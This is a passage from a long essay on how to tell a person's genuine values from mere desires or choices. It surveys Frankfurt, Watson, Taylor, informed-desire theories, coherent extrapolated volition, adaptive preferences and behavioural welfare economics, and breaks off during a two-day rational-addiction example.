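Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, starts from the fact that people have wants about their own wants. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. He describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but does not want to act on it by taking the drug.

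Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom keep taking the drug. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel pulled both ways but doesn't care which desire is stronger. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. A record of their drug use could not distinguish the three.

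On this account, Paul's craving is less his own than his desire to stop, because he wants the desire to stop to move him. Ruth's desire to practise law is strong enough to get her to work every morning, but in Brown's version of the story she does not endorse it on reflection. If she thought that her parents' wishes ought to move her, and was glad that they did, the same job would express a desire she had made her own. Colin has probably never asked whether he wants to want the dolls. Frankfurt allowed that adults sometimes act like wantons, on desires they have formed no view about, so his account does not settle whether Colin's desire is his own until Colin reflects on it.

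To apply the test, an observer needs to know how people regard their own motives, and their choices do not show this. Asking them only partly solves the problem, since Frankfurt thought people could be as conflicted and self-deceived about second-order desires as about first-order ones. He also said that people may form second-order volitions capriciously. Someone who has just seen a film about bankers might want to be ruthless for an afternoon, but that would hardly make ruthlessness one of his values.

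### Valuing something and merely desiring it

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) doubted that second-order desires have any special authority. He argued that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so it only adds another desire to a conflict. For example, Paul wants heroin, wants to refrain, and wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does. If that last want represents the real Paul only because a further want supports it, that further want would need support too, and so on without end.

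Frankfurt anticipated this regress and argued that a person can stop it by identifying "decisively" with a desire, which leaves no further question about higher-order desires. Watson thought this answer was either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment mattered rather than the level of the desire. He added that people usually commit to courses of action without first surveying their desires. Ruth, for example, might decide that painting is worth doing before she feels much desire to paint.

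Watson's own account separates wants by where they come from. A woman whose baby will not stop screaming may have a sudden urge to drown it in the bath, but she places no value on the baby's death. Her urge doesn't count in favour of drowning the baby at all, so there is nothing for other considerations to outweigh. In other cases, people value what they desire, but desire it far more strongly than they think it deserves. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that the person would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

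The object of a want does not show whether the person values it. Someone may want to eat out of hunger, for nourishment, or for pleasure. Watson also expected wanting and valuing to be hard to tell apart by behaviour, since valuing something partly means being disposed to pursue it. This anticipates much of the bundling argument. But he thought behaviour could count against a claim about values. If Ruth said she valued painting but never felt any inclination to paint, even with a free week and a box of paints, he would doubt her.

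His account also gives a reason not to remove every appetite from the data. People value many activities partly because of the appetites behind them. Most people would not be happy to take tasteless capsules that removed their hunger, even if the capsules kept them well nourished.

Paul's craving arises regardless of what he thinks of it, so on Watson's account it is a desire and not a value. Watson discusses two people who resemble Ruth. One is reluctant to move away from the family and feels guilty at the thought, though the reluctance persists only because of upbringing. The other grew up believing that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, despite seeing no reason to stay married. Such wants are easy to mistake for values, because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. Ruth's answer to a survey question about what a good daughter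 owes her parents might therefore reflect her upbringing rather than her own judgement.

Watson also noticed that some desires colour a person's judgement while they last. Colin may sincerely say in May that the dolls are worth having, though he would not have said so in January and will not in October. An interviewer would have to ask him more than once. Even then, a different answer in October might mean that his judgement had improved or only that his taste had changed. Sen was troubled by the same ambiguity in choices.

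Watson conceded that it is "something of a fiction" to suppose that most people have articulate life plans, but he thought everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

### Judging a want to be unworthy

Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which Watson included in the same anthology, distinguishes two ways people assess their desires. In weak evaluation, a person weighs one pleasure against another, as when someone puts off lunch to swim first. In strong evaluation, a person judges a desire to be noble or base, courageous or cowardly, fulfilling or trivial, so wanting something is not enough to make it good.

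The two kinds of evaluation also involve different conflicts. Lunch and a swim conflict only because of timing, so a person can have both by eating later. Someone who refuses to run away because it would be cowardly can't satisfy both the impulse and the ideal by rescheduling, because courage consists partly in resisting the impulse to run.

Taylor gives the example of a man who struggles with overeating. At first the man sees eating cream cake as a threat to his dignity. A friend then persuades him to think of it in terms of his cholesterol and how easily he can climb stairs. He may refuse as much cake as before, but Taylor argues that his motive has changed, because he no longer refuses it out of self-respect.

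Taylor thinks that people partly shape what matters to them when they put it into words, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn their values by asking. He still holds that people can describe themselves more or less truthfully. Brown makes a related point about Ruth's counterpart, who might have become dissatisfied with the law only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. In that case, the question would have helped create the preference it revealed.

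Taylor's distinction divides people whom Frankfurt would group together. Paul is making a strong evaluation if he wants to stop because he finds his life degrading, but he is weighing one satisfaction against another if he wants to stop only because heroin costs too much. Colin probably thinks of his dolls as neither noble nor base, which makes them a matter of taste. He might still feel ashamed if he realized how closely he had followed the crowd.

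Ruth's strong evaluations may conflict. She may think it cowardly to live by her parents' plans but also dishonourable to disappoint people who gave up so much for her. Taylor discusses a harder case, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man has to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance. Sartre thought the man could only settle the matter by choosing. Taylor replies that if choosing created the two claims on him, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one void. The claims bind him before he chooses, and the one he fails to honour remains. An observer who saw him stay with his mother and concluded that he cared little about his country would be wrong.

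To use Taylor's account, an observer has to know the words and contrasts in which people understand their options, so the account favours articulate people. People who cannot explain why an act would be shameful may still refuse to do it, and Edelman gave this as one reason for taking choices seriously. One of the thick models that Edelman and colleagues list treats values as policies of attention, roughly what a person looks for when choosing. These may be easier to describe than what makes a life noble.

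### What a fully informed person would want

Other philosophers start with wants that rest on mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. If the marriage would make her miserable, getting what she wants will not benefit her. A natural solution is to consider what she would want if she knew the facts. *On the limits of idealized values* notes that people often reason this way about themselves, asking what they would think if they understood a situation better or if some emotion were not blinding them.

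Richard Brandt developed one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly imagined the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton's 1986 version, which Shemmer (2011) quotes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds a step by defining a person's good as what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. The extra step is needed because the two are in different positions. A fully informed Paul would have no use for a leaflet about treatment, but he would want the actual Paul to read one.

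The versions can give different answers about addiction. Paul may already know everything relevant about heroin and still crave it, so his craving could survive any amount of vivid imagining. Railton's version avoids this problem because the informed Paul could know how strong the craving is and still want Paul to be rid of it. Colin's case is easier because he only needs to learn how quickly such crazes pass and how little the dolls will interest him by Christmas. Ruth would need to know how thirty years of painting would have gone, and neither her choices nor an interview can show that. Welfare economists have a related method, called preference laundering, which corrects preferences for error and bias.

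David Sobel had already argued that the approach was "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). The writer Gwern reconstructs his reasoning in *Against utilitarianism*. Applied to Ruth, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To compare a life of painting with a life in law, her adviser has to know what each is like.
2. Some of that knowledge comes only from living the life.
3. If the adviser lives the lives one after the other, the first will affect how she experiences the second. Someone who has already spent a career selling paintings will not feel what a newcomer feels at her first sale.
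4. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, every life feels as it should, but each judgement comes from someone who knows only one life.
5. Those judgements may conflict, and no one remembers enough to settle the conflict.

Sobel also argued that a person's evaluations change over time, so even one life yields many informed advisers, who may disagree. Gwern replies that Sobel requires an adviser who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet. An adviser who could make rough comparisons would still be useful. In the discussion after the summary, one reader suggests that some pairs of lives may have no definite ranking, much as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

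Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. She argued first that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, but an adviser may need feelings the person lacks to understand every option. Someone without empathy may have no reason to care what an empathetic version of himself would want for him. Her second objection was that some choices are about what sort of person to become. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity would have to adapt so completely to each that he would have no settled personality left on which to base a preference.

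Norlin was not persuaded that Rosati had shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything, and might not apply to people who know only as much as they are capable of knowing. Rosati also argued that people may hold ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu replied in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are themselves among a person's motives.

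The more modest version seems enough for Colin, and perhaps for Paul, because an adviser would need little more than ordinary facts about dolls and drugs. Rosati's second objection matters most for Ruth. She might be glad of her life after thirty years of painting or after thirty years in court, and the facts alone would not show which of these two possible Ruths should advise her.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should correct wants if wants are what make things good. He compared this to replacing a watch's battery, which people do because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If it did, the watch could never be wrong. Likewise, a philosopher who corrects Ruth's wants seems to assume that there is something they can be wrong about, and this assumption cannot come from her wants alone.

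### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a version of the informed-adviser idea for machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In a passage quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he defined this volition as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. An AI would predict those wishes and act on the ones that converged. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the idea was that programming an AI with what people think they want would not be enough.

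Yudkowsky later explained the idea in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, using the example of a man who reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it contains water. An AI with a perfect model of his behaviour would predict that he will drink the bleach, but it should bring him water. Yudkowsky's solution is to separate the man's values from his beliefs, replace the false beliefs with true ones, and rerun the decision.

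In a separate comment on the same post, he answers Sobel's objections. He accepts that a person's informed selves might disagree, and suggests modelling a range of them and letting them vote in a kind of parliament, an idea he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He says that an AI could compare possible lives without needing amnesia, by examining models of them. He also doubts that living a life always qualifies someone to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He argues that the possible future should be judged by his present values, and that the cravings he would have in that future should not count directly.

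These replies are reasonable, especially since an AI needs only a procedure that finds a person's good well enough, whereas Brandt and Railton were trying to say what that good is. But the reply about heroin assumes that the AI already knows which of a person's present motives are values. Paul is addicted now, so the AI could not simply defer to his present motives.

A similar problem is easy to miss in the bleach example. Yudkowsky treats building an accurate model of how someone decides as straightforward in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even perfect knowledge of what a person does would fit many different combinations of aims and ways of pursuing them. Almost everyone would agree on how to separate the two for the man with the glass, but they might disagree about Ruth, since her parents' wishes could be modelled as one of her values or as a pressure on her.

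Yudkowsky's definition also has the problem that Watson found in Frankfurt's account. It appeals to the people we wish we were. That wish is a second-order desire, and Ruth's parents may have taught it to her. Learning more might also change people beyond recognition. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a large grid of simulated cells will develop. If enough learning would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the scientist, he might reasonably ask why the scientist's wishes should count as his.

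Yudkowsky's AI would act only where extrapolated wishes agree, so it need not impose one side's view when they conflict. But it might then do little for people like Ruth, whose possible selves want different things.

### Wants that shrink to fit the options

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a title taken from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. For Elster, this change happens without the person noticing, unlike deliberately training oneself to be content with less. Ruth may have come to find painters pretentious only after she gave up hope of being one. If a gallery then offered her a place and she refused, her refusal would look like a sincere preference for law, and in a way it would be one.

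Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to expect better. Nussbaum concludes that satisfied preferences are a poor measure of how well people are doing. She judges their situation by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics. She defends the list with moral argument rather than deriving it from what people choose.

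Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps a standard of this kind but is more cautious about when to apply it. She focuses on preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed under bad conditions, and that they would probably change under better ones. She warns outsiders against assuming that deprived people cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats last may believe that she deserves less, or she may have worked out that she would lose more by quarrelling with her husband's family than by eating less. These two women need different kinds of help, even though they behave the same way at meals.

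John Christman judged whether a want is a person's own by how the person acquired it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. The person must also be able to reflect clearly and without self-deception. In later work, he asked whether people would feel alienated from a trait if they reflected on how they came to have it. On either version, the same desire could be autonomous in one person but not in another who has the same opinion of it today, because they acquired it differently.

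### If all values come from social life

All these accounts face the objection that people's values are socially formed. Nobody is born valuing justice or art. People learn such values from parents, teachers and friends, often through the same praise and disapproval that push them into careers they dislike. Ruth's love of painting may have begun with a teacher who praised her drawings. If social influence made a want inauthentic, she would have no authentic wants to return to.

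Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and model people as something like language models that have absorbed a culture and act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this. Economists usually take tastes as given and ask how people pursue them, but in this theory tastes emerge from experience, interaction and culture. Colin would buy the dolls because that is what people in his office do now, and Ruth would go to court because that is what a daughter like her does. Leibo and colleagues think people do more than conform, because people belong to several communities at once and change what it means to be a certain kind of person as they go.

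Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the same facts about social norms as rational-choice theories, with fewer assumptions. That would be a reason to prefer it as an explanation of behaviour, but it would not show that every social influence deserves the same treatment. Ruth's parents would have influenced her if they had argued for the law and answered her doubts, and also if they had threatened never to speak to her again. Both influences are social, so people distinguish them by how they worked.

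The usual reply to the objection is therefore to stop looking for wants with a pure origin and ask whether the person still has a want after learning how it arose. Suppose Colin learns that the manufacturer held back stock to create queues and paid a colleague of his to bring the first doll to work. If he feels foolish and loses interest, the want fails the test. Suppose Ruth learns that her father pushed her towards the law because he had failed to become a lawyer himself. She might resent it, or she might decide that she has come to love the work anyway, in which case her want passes. Edelman and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they distinguish people who change their values after reconsidering what is important, and would endorse the change on further reflection, from people whose values drift under outside pressure.

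But the same influences may have produced both the want and the person's opinion of it. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson points to the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth to enjoy their place in it. Their second-order desires might fit their first-order desires perfectly. Watson admits that the problem affects his own theory as much as Frankfurt's. A citizen who learned about the conditioning might well approve of it, because the conditioning instilled that approval too.

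Christman's requirement that people be able to reflect clearly is meant to exclude such cases. It needs a definition of clear reflection, however, and Leibo and colleagues treat standards of good reasoning as cultural norms too. If they are right, even what counts as a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, in Watson's sense, depends on the culture. The test can still be useful, because people can use one standard to criticize another, and most cultures have some idea of brainwashing. But an observer who applies it is relying on a view about how people ought to think.

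Another possibility is that a want can be a person's own without having the right kind of beginning. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that a desire may belong to someone because of the role it plays in their life, whether or not they adopted it freely. If Ruth has built her friendships and her sense of what she is good at around the courtroom, her wish to practise law may have become hers however it started. This fits many people's experience of careers and religions, but it could also fit a long addiction around which someone has organized their whole life.

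Brown combines several of these ideas in an account of authenticity that has more than one dimension, so a person can be more authentic than someone else in one respect and less so in another. One dimension is Frankfurt's, the fit between what people do and the desires they endorse. The other is self-understanding. Ruth cannot act on her deeper desires until she knows what they are, and Brown thinks she may have to construct them in part. Other people can help with this. In one of Brown's examples, a mother asks a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. Her question is a social influence on his choice of career, as the pressure from Ruth's parents was on hers, but it helps him understand what he is choosing.

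Brown adds that advice is most useful when the person knows the reasons behind it. He criticizes recommender systems for relying on behaviour that reveals little about what users endorse. He leaves open whether authenticity also requires lasting commitment, a requirement that would count against Colin's authenticity if he took up a new craze every month.

To apply the test of surviving knowledge, an observer needs to know the history of a want and the person's considered response to that history. Later choices sometimes show part of that response. If Colin stops buying dolls the day after he learns about the marketing, his purchases are fairly good evidence of what he now thinks of them. But Paul may learn exactly how he became addicted to heroin, reject the craving completely, and still buy more that evening, in which case his purchases would not show that he rejects it.

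## Rules in welfare economics for deciding which choices count

Welfare economists have tried to measure benefit by people's choices while setting aside those that look unreliable. To judge whether a cigarette tax leaves smokers better off, for example, they cannot ask every smoker how the habit began and what they now think of it. John Harsanyi gave an influential version of this approach in a 1977 essay, which distinguished manifest preferences, shown in behaviour, from true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought policy should serve true preferences.

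He also left out preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. This exclusion is different because a calm, well-informed sadist still has sadistic preferences. In 1986, the political theorist Robert Goodin used the phrase "laundering preferences" for filtering people's preferences before adding them up into a social decision. He argued that laundering can be a way of respecting people, since they may have preferences they would rather not have. But an economist with only these ideas and purchase records could not tell which purchases to exclude.

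### A ranking from choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, supply a procedure. They don't look for true preferences behind people's choices, and suggest that choices may deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Their framework has three parts:

- A choice situation is a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The ancillary condition d is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the order of a list or the time of day.
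- The welfare-relevant domain is the collection of choice situations from which the analyst takes guidance.
- Option x is better for a person than option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in any situation in the domain where x is available.

This rule cannot rank options in a circle, as Ana's lunches show. Suppose she takes a burger over salad, salad over soup, and soup over a burger. No ordinary ranking fits these choices. One day the canteen serves all three and she takes the burger. She has now chosen the burger when soup was available and soup when the burger was available, so the rule does not rank that pair. It still ranks the burger above the salad and the salad above the soup. The same reasoning rules out a circle of any length, because whichever option she takes from the full menu, she takes it when the option that supposedly beats it is also available. The argument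 requires a choice from every finite set of options. Where observations are missing, the analyst has to predict the choice with a model.

When a person picks something from a menu within the domain, the rule also never ranks another item on that menu as better for them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

Because of this deference, the rule often yields no answer. In a well-known experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. If one person gave both answers, the rule would establish only that the mug was worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her.

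Now take Martin, a smoker who sometimes decides in the evening what to carry with him the next day. At a clinic he picks nicotine patches over cigarettes. At a bar he picks cigarettes over patches. In neither place does he ever pick cigars when he could have one of the others. The verdicts depend on which situations the analyst counts:

| Situations in the domain | Patches or cigarettes? | Cigars |
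|---|---|---|
| Clinic and bar | No verdict | Worse than both |
| Clinic only | Patches are better | Worse than both |
| Bar only | Cigarettes are better | Worse than both |

Bernheim and Rangel call removing choice situations from the analysis "pruning". Pruning lets the rule rank options it could not rank before, but the rule works equally well whichever situation the analyst removes.

### Grounds for removing the bar

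Asking Martin which of his choices should count doesn't settle the question, because his answer is another choice that may depend on where he makes it. He may side with his clinic choices while he is at the clinic and say the opposite at the bar. An economist could then ask him to choose between those two answers, but the same problem would recur without end. Watson found the same regress in Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that they can hardly imagine a compelling justification, from choices alone, for letting such higher-level choices decide which others count.

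Counting how often Martin makes each choice does not help much either. If he visits the bar four nights a week and the clinic twice a year, a majority rule favours cigarettes, even though he may think most clearly at the clinic.

Another option is to keep only decisions that settle a whole plan at once and drop those that people make step by step. Bernheim and Rangel apply this restriction to a standard model of someone who gives extra weight to the present. The best plan by their rule is then the one the person would choose on the first day. This result comes from a gap in the data and doesn't show that foresight is better. Nobody can choose what they consumed last year, so after the first day no choice compares plans that began differently.

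Bernheim and Rangel put most trust in evidence that the person misread the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Few people would infer that they wanted to walk in front of a car. Bernheim and Rangel would class the situation as suspect and look instead at crossings where the visitors were paying attention.

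They treat addiction similarly. Drawing on neuroscience, they argue that part of the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and that repeated drug use makes this system malfunction when the person encounters cues associated with the drug. The smell of smoke in the bar might therefore lead Martin to overestimate how much tomorrow's cigarettes will benefit him. If so, the analyst has a reason to discard that choice and rely on choices he makes away from such cues.

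The argument holds only if the cue distorts Martin's forecast of how cigarettes will affect him, rather than just making him want them more. The analyst must also be right to treat the bar as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing this by asking whether a feature would still matter in the same way if someone else made the decision. A car is the same colour whoever chooses it, so colour is part of the option. They treat hunger as part of the person's circumstances, not as an ancillary condition, because it affects the experience of eating. If Martin had been choosing a cigarette to smoke at the bar with his beer, the setting might have changed the pleasure of smoking, in which case his two choices would not have conflicted.

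### Errors of fact and disputed aims

Edelman and colleagues object that rules of this kind rely on outside judgements, such as deciding which conditions are ancillary. Their footnotes make it unclear who proposed each rule. They cite Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy for excluding choices made under addiction, though Becker and Murphy model addiction as rational, and they cite Bernheim and Rangel for laundering. This slip does not weaken their argument and, if anything, Becker and Murphy's model supports it, since an economist who accepted the model would see no reason to discard Martin's choice at the bar.

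Bernheim responded to this worry in a 2016 paper by distinguishing direct judgements, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about the means to those outcomes. For example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box because she remembers it as holding bananas, but it holds pears. If she had looked inside it, she would have taken the red box, which holds apples. An analyst who discards her choice corrects her memory without overriding her taste in fruit. Bernheim argues that economic research has exposed many faulty indirect judgements but has never shown that people like something "too much". He thinks such a claim is only a disagreement about what makes a good life.

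This is a good reply because it reduces the imported assumption to one that most people share, that a choice deserves less deference when the chooser has the facts wrong. But it limits what the filter can remove. The filter might remove Colin's purchases of dolls, if he wrongly expected to enjoy them for years. The lawyer who takes a promotion because she dreads her family's reaction predicts that reaction accurately, so her choice stays in the domain and counts in favour of the promotion. On Bernheim's definition, the method can sometimes detect addiction and fads, but it will usually miss social pressure.

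Analysts who want to remove the influence of social pressure need a stronger premise. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes Daniel Hausman's list of flaws that make preferences a poor guide to welfare, which includes conformity, inattention and addiction. Someone who follows Hausman could discard the lawyer's choice, but they would first have to say when going along with other people is a flaw. Testing the lawyer's memory or arithmetic would not settle that.

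It is also unclear where direct judgements begin. If Norma ultimately wants the pleasure of eating, her choice of fruit is also only a means. Direct judgements would then be rare in the choices that concern regulators, because someone buying a car or a pension is nearly always predicting consequences. An analyst who distrusted every prediction would have few choices left to rely on.

### Whether there is a rational person underneath

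Infante and colleagues challenge a more basic assumption made by economists who try to reconstruct what people would choose without errors. These economists seem to picture a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and to assume that removing the shell's distortions would reveal stable preferences. Infante and colleagues point out that nobody has described how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be stable.

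They test the picture on Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a version of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact about food. This SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. But those facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. Joe's lack of a settled preference would then not be an error, and correcting his errors would not reveal such a preference.

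A field experiment they describe has the same structure. Workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and more of them picked unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of choosing seems a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, but the inconsistency does not show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has almost certainly misread it. They also accept that a doctor may need to remove inconsistencies from an unconscious patient's survey answers to reach a decision, which they call regularisation, provided the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

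Bernheim agrees with much of this. He doubts that true preferences exist, and thinks people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, perhaps with different weights each time. His framework allows for this because it leaves conflicting choices unresolved when neither rests on a misunderstanding. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden grants that leaving these conflicts unresolved requires no inner agent, but maintains that excluding choices still requires one.

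His example is an experiment that Bernheim helped conduct. Participants valued pairs of investments with identical payouts, one described by its final sum and the other by its rate of return. For instance, $10 that grows to $20.12 in twelve years is the same investment as $10 compounding at 6% a year over that time. When people who did not understand compound interest valued the two differently, the researchers treated the valuation based on the final sum as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other. Ordinary investors may not first work out the final sum and then decide how much they care about waiting, so the analyst cannot simply correct the first step and keep the second.

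Sugden seems right that failing a test of compound interest does not prove that a particular valuation was mistaken. But for someone who wants to know what they can spend in twelve years, being told the final sum is somewhat more useful than being told the interest rate. One could check this by testing whether people who know only the rate would pay to learn the final sum, while people who know the final sum would pay nothing to learn the rate.

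Others have tried to defend the method without assuming an inner agent. Johanna Thoma's *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the criticism if economists rethink its foundations. As Sugden reports her view, the preferences that matter are those a person would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests. He replies that people's sense of what matters to them may shift with momentary cues, just as their choices do. *The econ within or the econ above* proposes that purification should rely on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a process of reasoning, so there is no need to describe an inner reasoner. But the workers could make their snack choices consistent by always taking the apple or by always taking the Mars bar,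 so consistency alone would not select one.

### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden's own proposal, the opportunity criterion, is to judge economic arrangements by what they allow people to obtain if they want it, rather than by how well choices satisfy preferences. The criterion applies whether or not people's preferences are coherent. He compares it to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better even if you don't know whether you will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs, and a financial adviser can recommend it without judging any of those plans.

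Sugden addresses his proposal to citizens deciding what rules they want to live under, and it suits that purpose well. Martin should be able to buy both patches and cigarettes, and nobody needs to decide which purchase expresses his values. The proposal is less useful to anyone who must act for him. A cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and a recommender system has to put something at the top of the feed. Every option remains available whatever goes first, so counting opportunities does not settle which arrangement is better. People also sometimes want fewer options, like the diner who prefers a restaurant that does not serve hamburgers. Sugden's criterion can accommodate that wish by letting her choose among restaurants, but it gives no special authority to her reasons for avoiding those that serve hamburgers.

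### When choosing itself feels good or bad

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) describes a problem that remains even if people make no mistakes. Choosing can make a person feel guilt, pride or anxiety that they would not feel in the same way if somebody else had decided. In the paper's example, a woman again called Norma must divide some money with a friend. She would love to have it all but can't bear to be the one who leaves her friend with nothing.

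An example with invented numbers shows why her choices are misleading. Suppose getting $10 without having to choose it is worth 10 to her, and an even split is worth 5. If she takes everything herself, guilt subtracts 8 and leaves 2, so she splits the money. If she could choose between dividing the money herself and having a third party give her all of it, she would still feel responsible for the outcome, so she would again choose to split. A different woman who disliked unequal outcomes, however they came about, would make the same choices.

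This undermines a method that looked promising earlier, learning about temptation from people's choices between menus, because picking a menu is also a choice and can bring its own guilt. Bernheim and colleagues prove that, with standard choice data, an analyst can measure welfare in such cases only by assuming that these feelings do not matter at some higher level of choice. They also prove that no choice data can test this assumption.

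Their solution is to ask people which mental states they expect from each option, such as guilt or satisfaction with the money, and to use people's choices to estimate how much weight each state carries. They then apply those weights to outcomes that people did not choose for themselves. In their experiment, participants divided money with a partner, or a computer did it for them. People gained more from the same division when the computer had chosen it, and the difference was greater for unequal divisions. An economist who looked only at choices would overstate how much participants benefited from equal divisions, and could even conclude that they wanted an equal division imposed on them when the opposite was true. Reports of happiness and satisfaction alone were not enough either, because other feelings also helped to predict what people chose.

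The method makes progress on the bundling problem because it separates caring about an outcome from the discomfort of being responsible for it. But it still measures welfare rather than values. Norma may feel guilty because she believes in fairness. If so, an assistant that quietly arranged for her to receive everything would raise her measured welfare but might go against that belief.

### Is an imported assumption a defect?

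Edelman and colleagues are right that every rule for discarding choices brings in a premise from outside. But counting every choice also requires a premise, namely that Martin's choice at the bar deserves as much weight as his choice at the clinic. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such premise is always needed, since behaviour alone fits almost any account of what a person wants. Edelman's own earlier proposal also excludes choices, counting only "meaningful choices", which express a person's values as Edelman defines them. He cites Bernheim and Rangel in support of keeping the normal structure of welfare economics around this rule.

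An imported premise is therefore a defect only when the analyst hides it, or when the result depends on it and the people affected would reject it. Almost everyone accepts that a customer would rather pay less for the same electricity, but many would dispute that conforming to one's family is a flaw. Bernheim and Rangel's framework handles this difference well because an analyst can report the ranking with and without each exclusion. In Martin's case, a reader can see that the whole disagreement concerns one pair of options and one evening at the bar.

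Edelman and colleagues make the stronger complaint that these methods work only by removing choices. Suppose everyone agrees to leave out the choices Martin makes at the bar, so that patches rank above cigarettes. That ranking is the same whether he wants to protect his lungs or keep smoke away from a daughter with asthma. Smoking only at work might solve most of his problem if his concern is his daughter, but it would do little for his lungs.

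## Consumption records on addiction, impulse and fads

In the example, Martin's choices at the clinic and the bar visibly conflicted because he had the same options in both places. A shop's records usually show only what he bought, when and at what price. Economists try to learn about motives from such records by looking for outside changes, such as a new tax or a cold spell, because people with different motives should respond to them differently.

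### A smoker who plans ahead

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that people usually follow a consistent plan even when they are strongly addicted. In their model, past smoking builds up a stock that fades over time. A bigger stock makes the smoker worse off, because the same number of cigarettes gives less satisfaction, but it also increases the benefit of smoking one more. A rational addict takes both effects into account and chooses the plan with the highest total utility over a lifetime. Becker and Murphy call a good addictive for someone if using more of it now leads that person to use more later, so people can be addicted to jogging or religion as well as to heroin.

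A version with only two days and invented numbers shows how such planning works. Martin smokes c₁ cigarettes today at price p₁ and c₂ tomorrow at price p₂, and his net benefits are

Today: 10c₁ − c₁²/2 − p₁c₁

Tomorrow: (10 + 0.5c₁)c₂ − c₂²/2 − 9c₁ − p₂c₂

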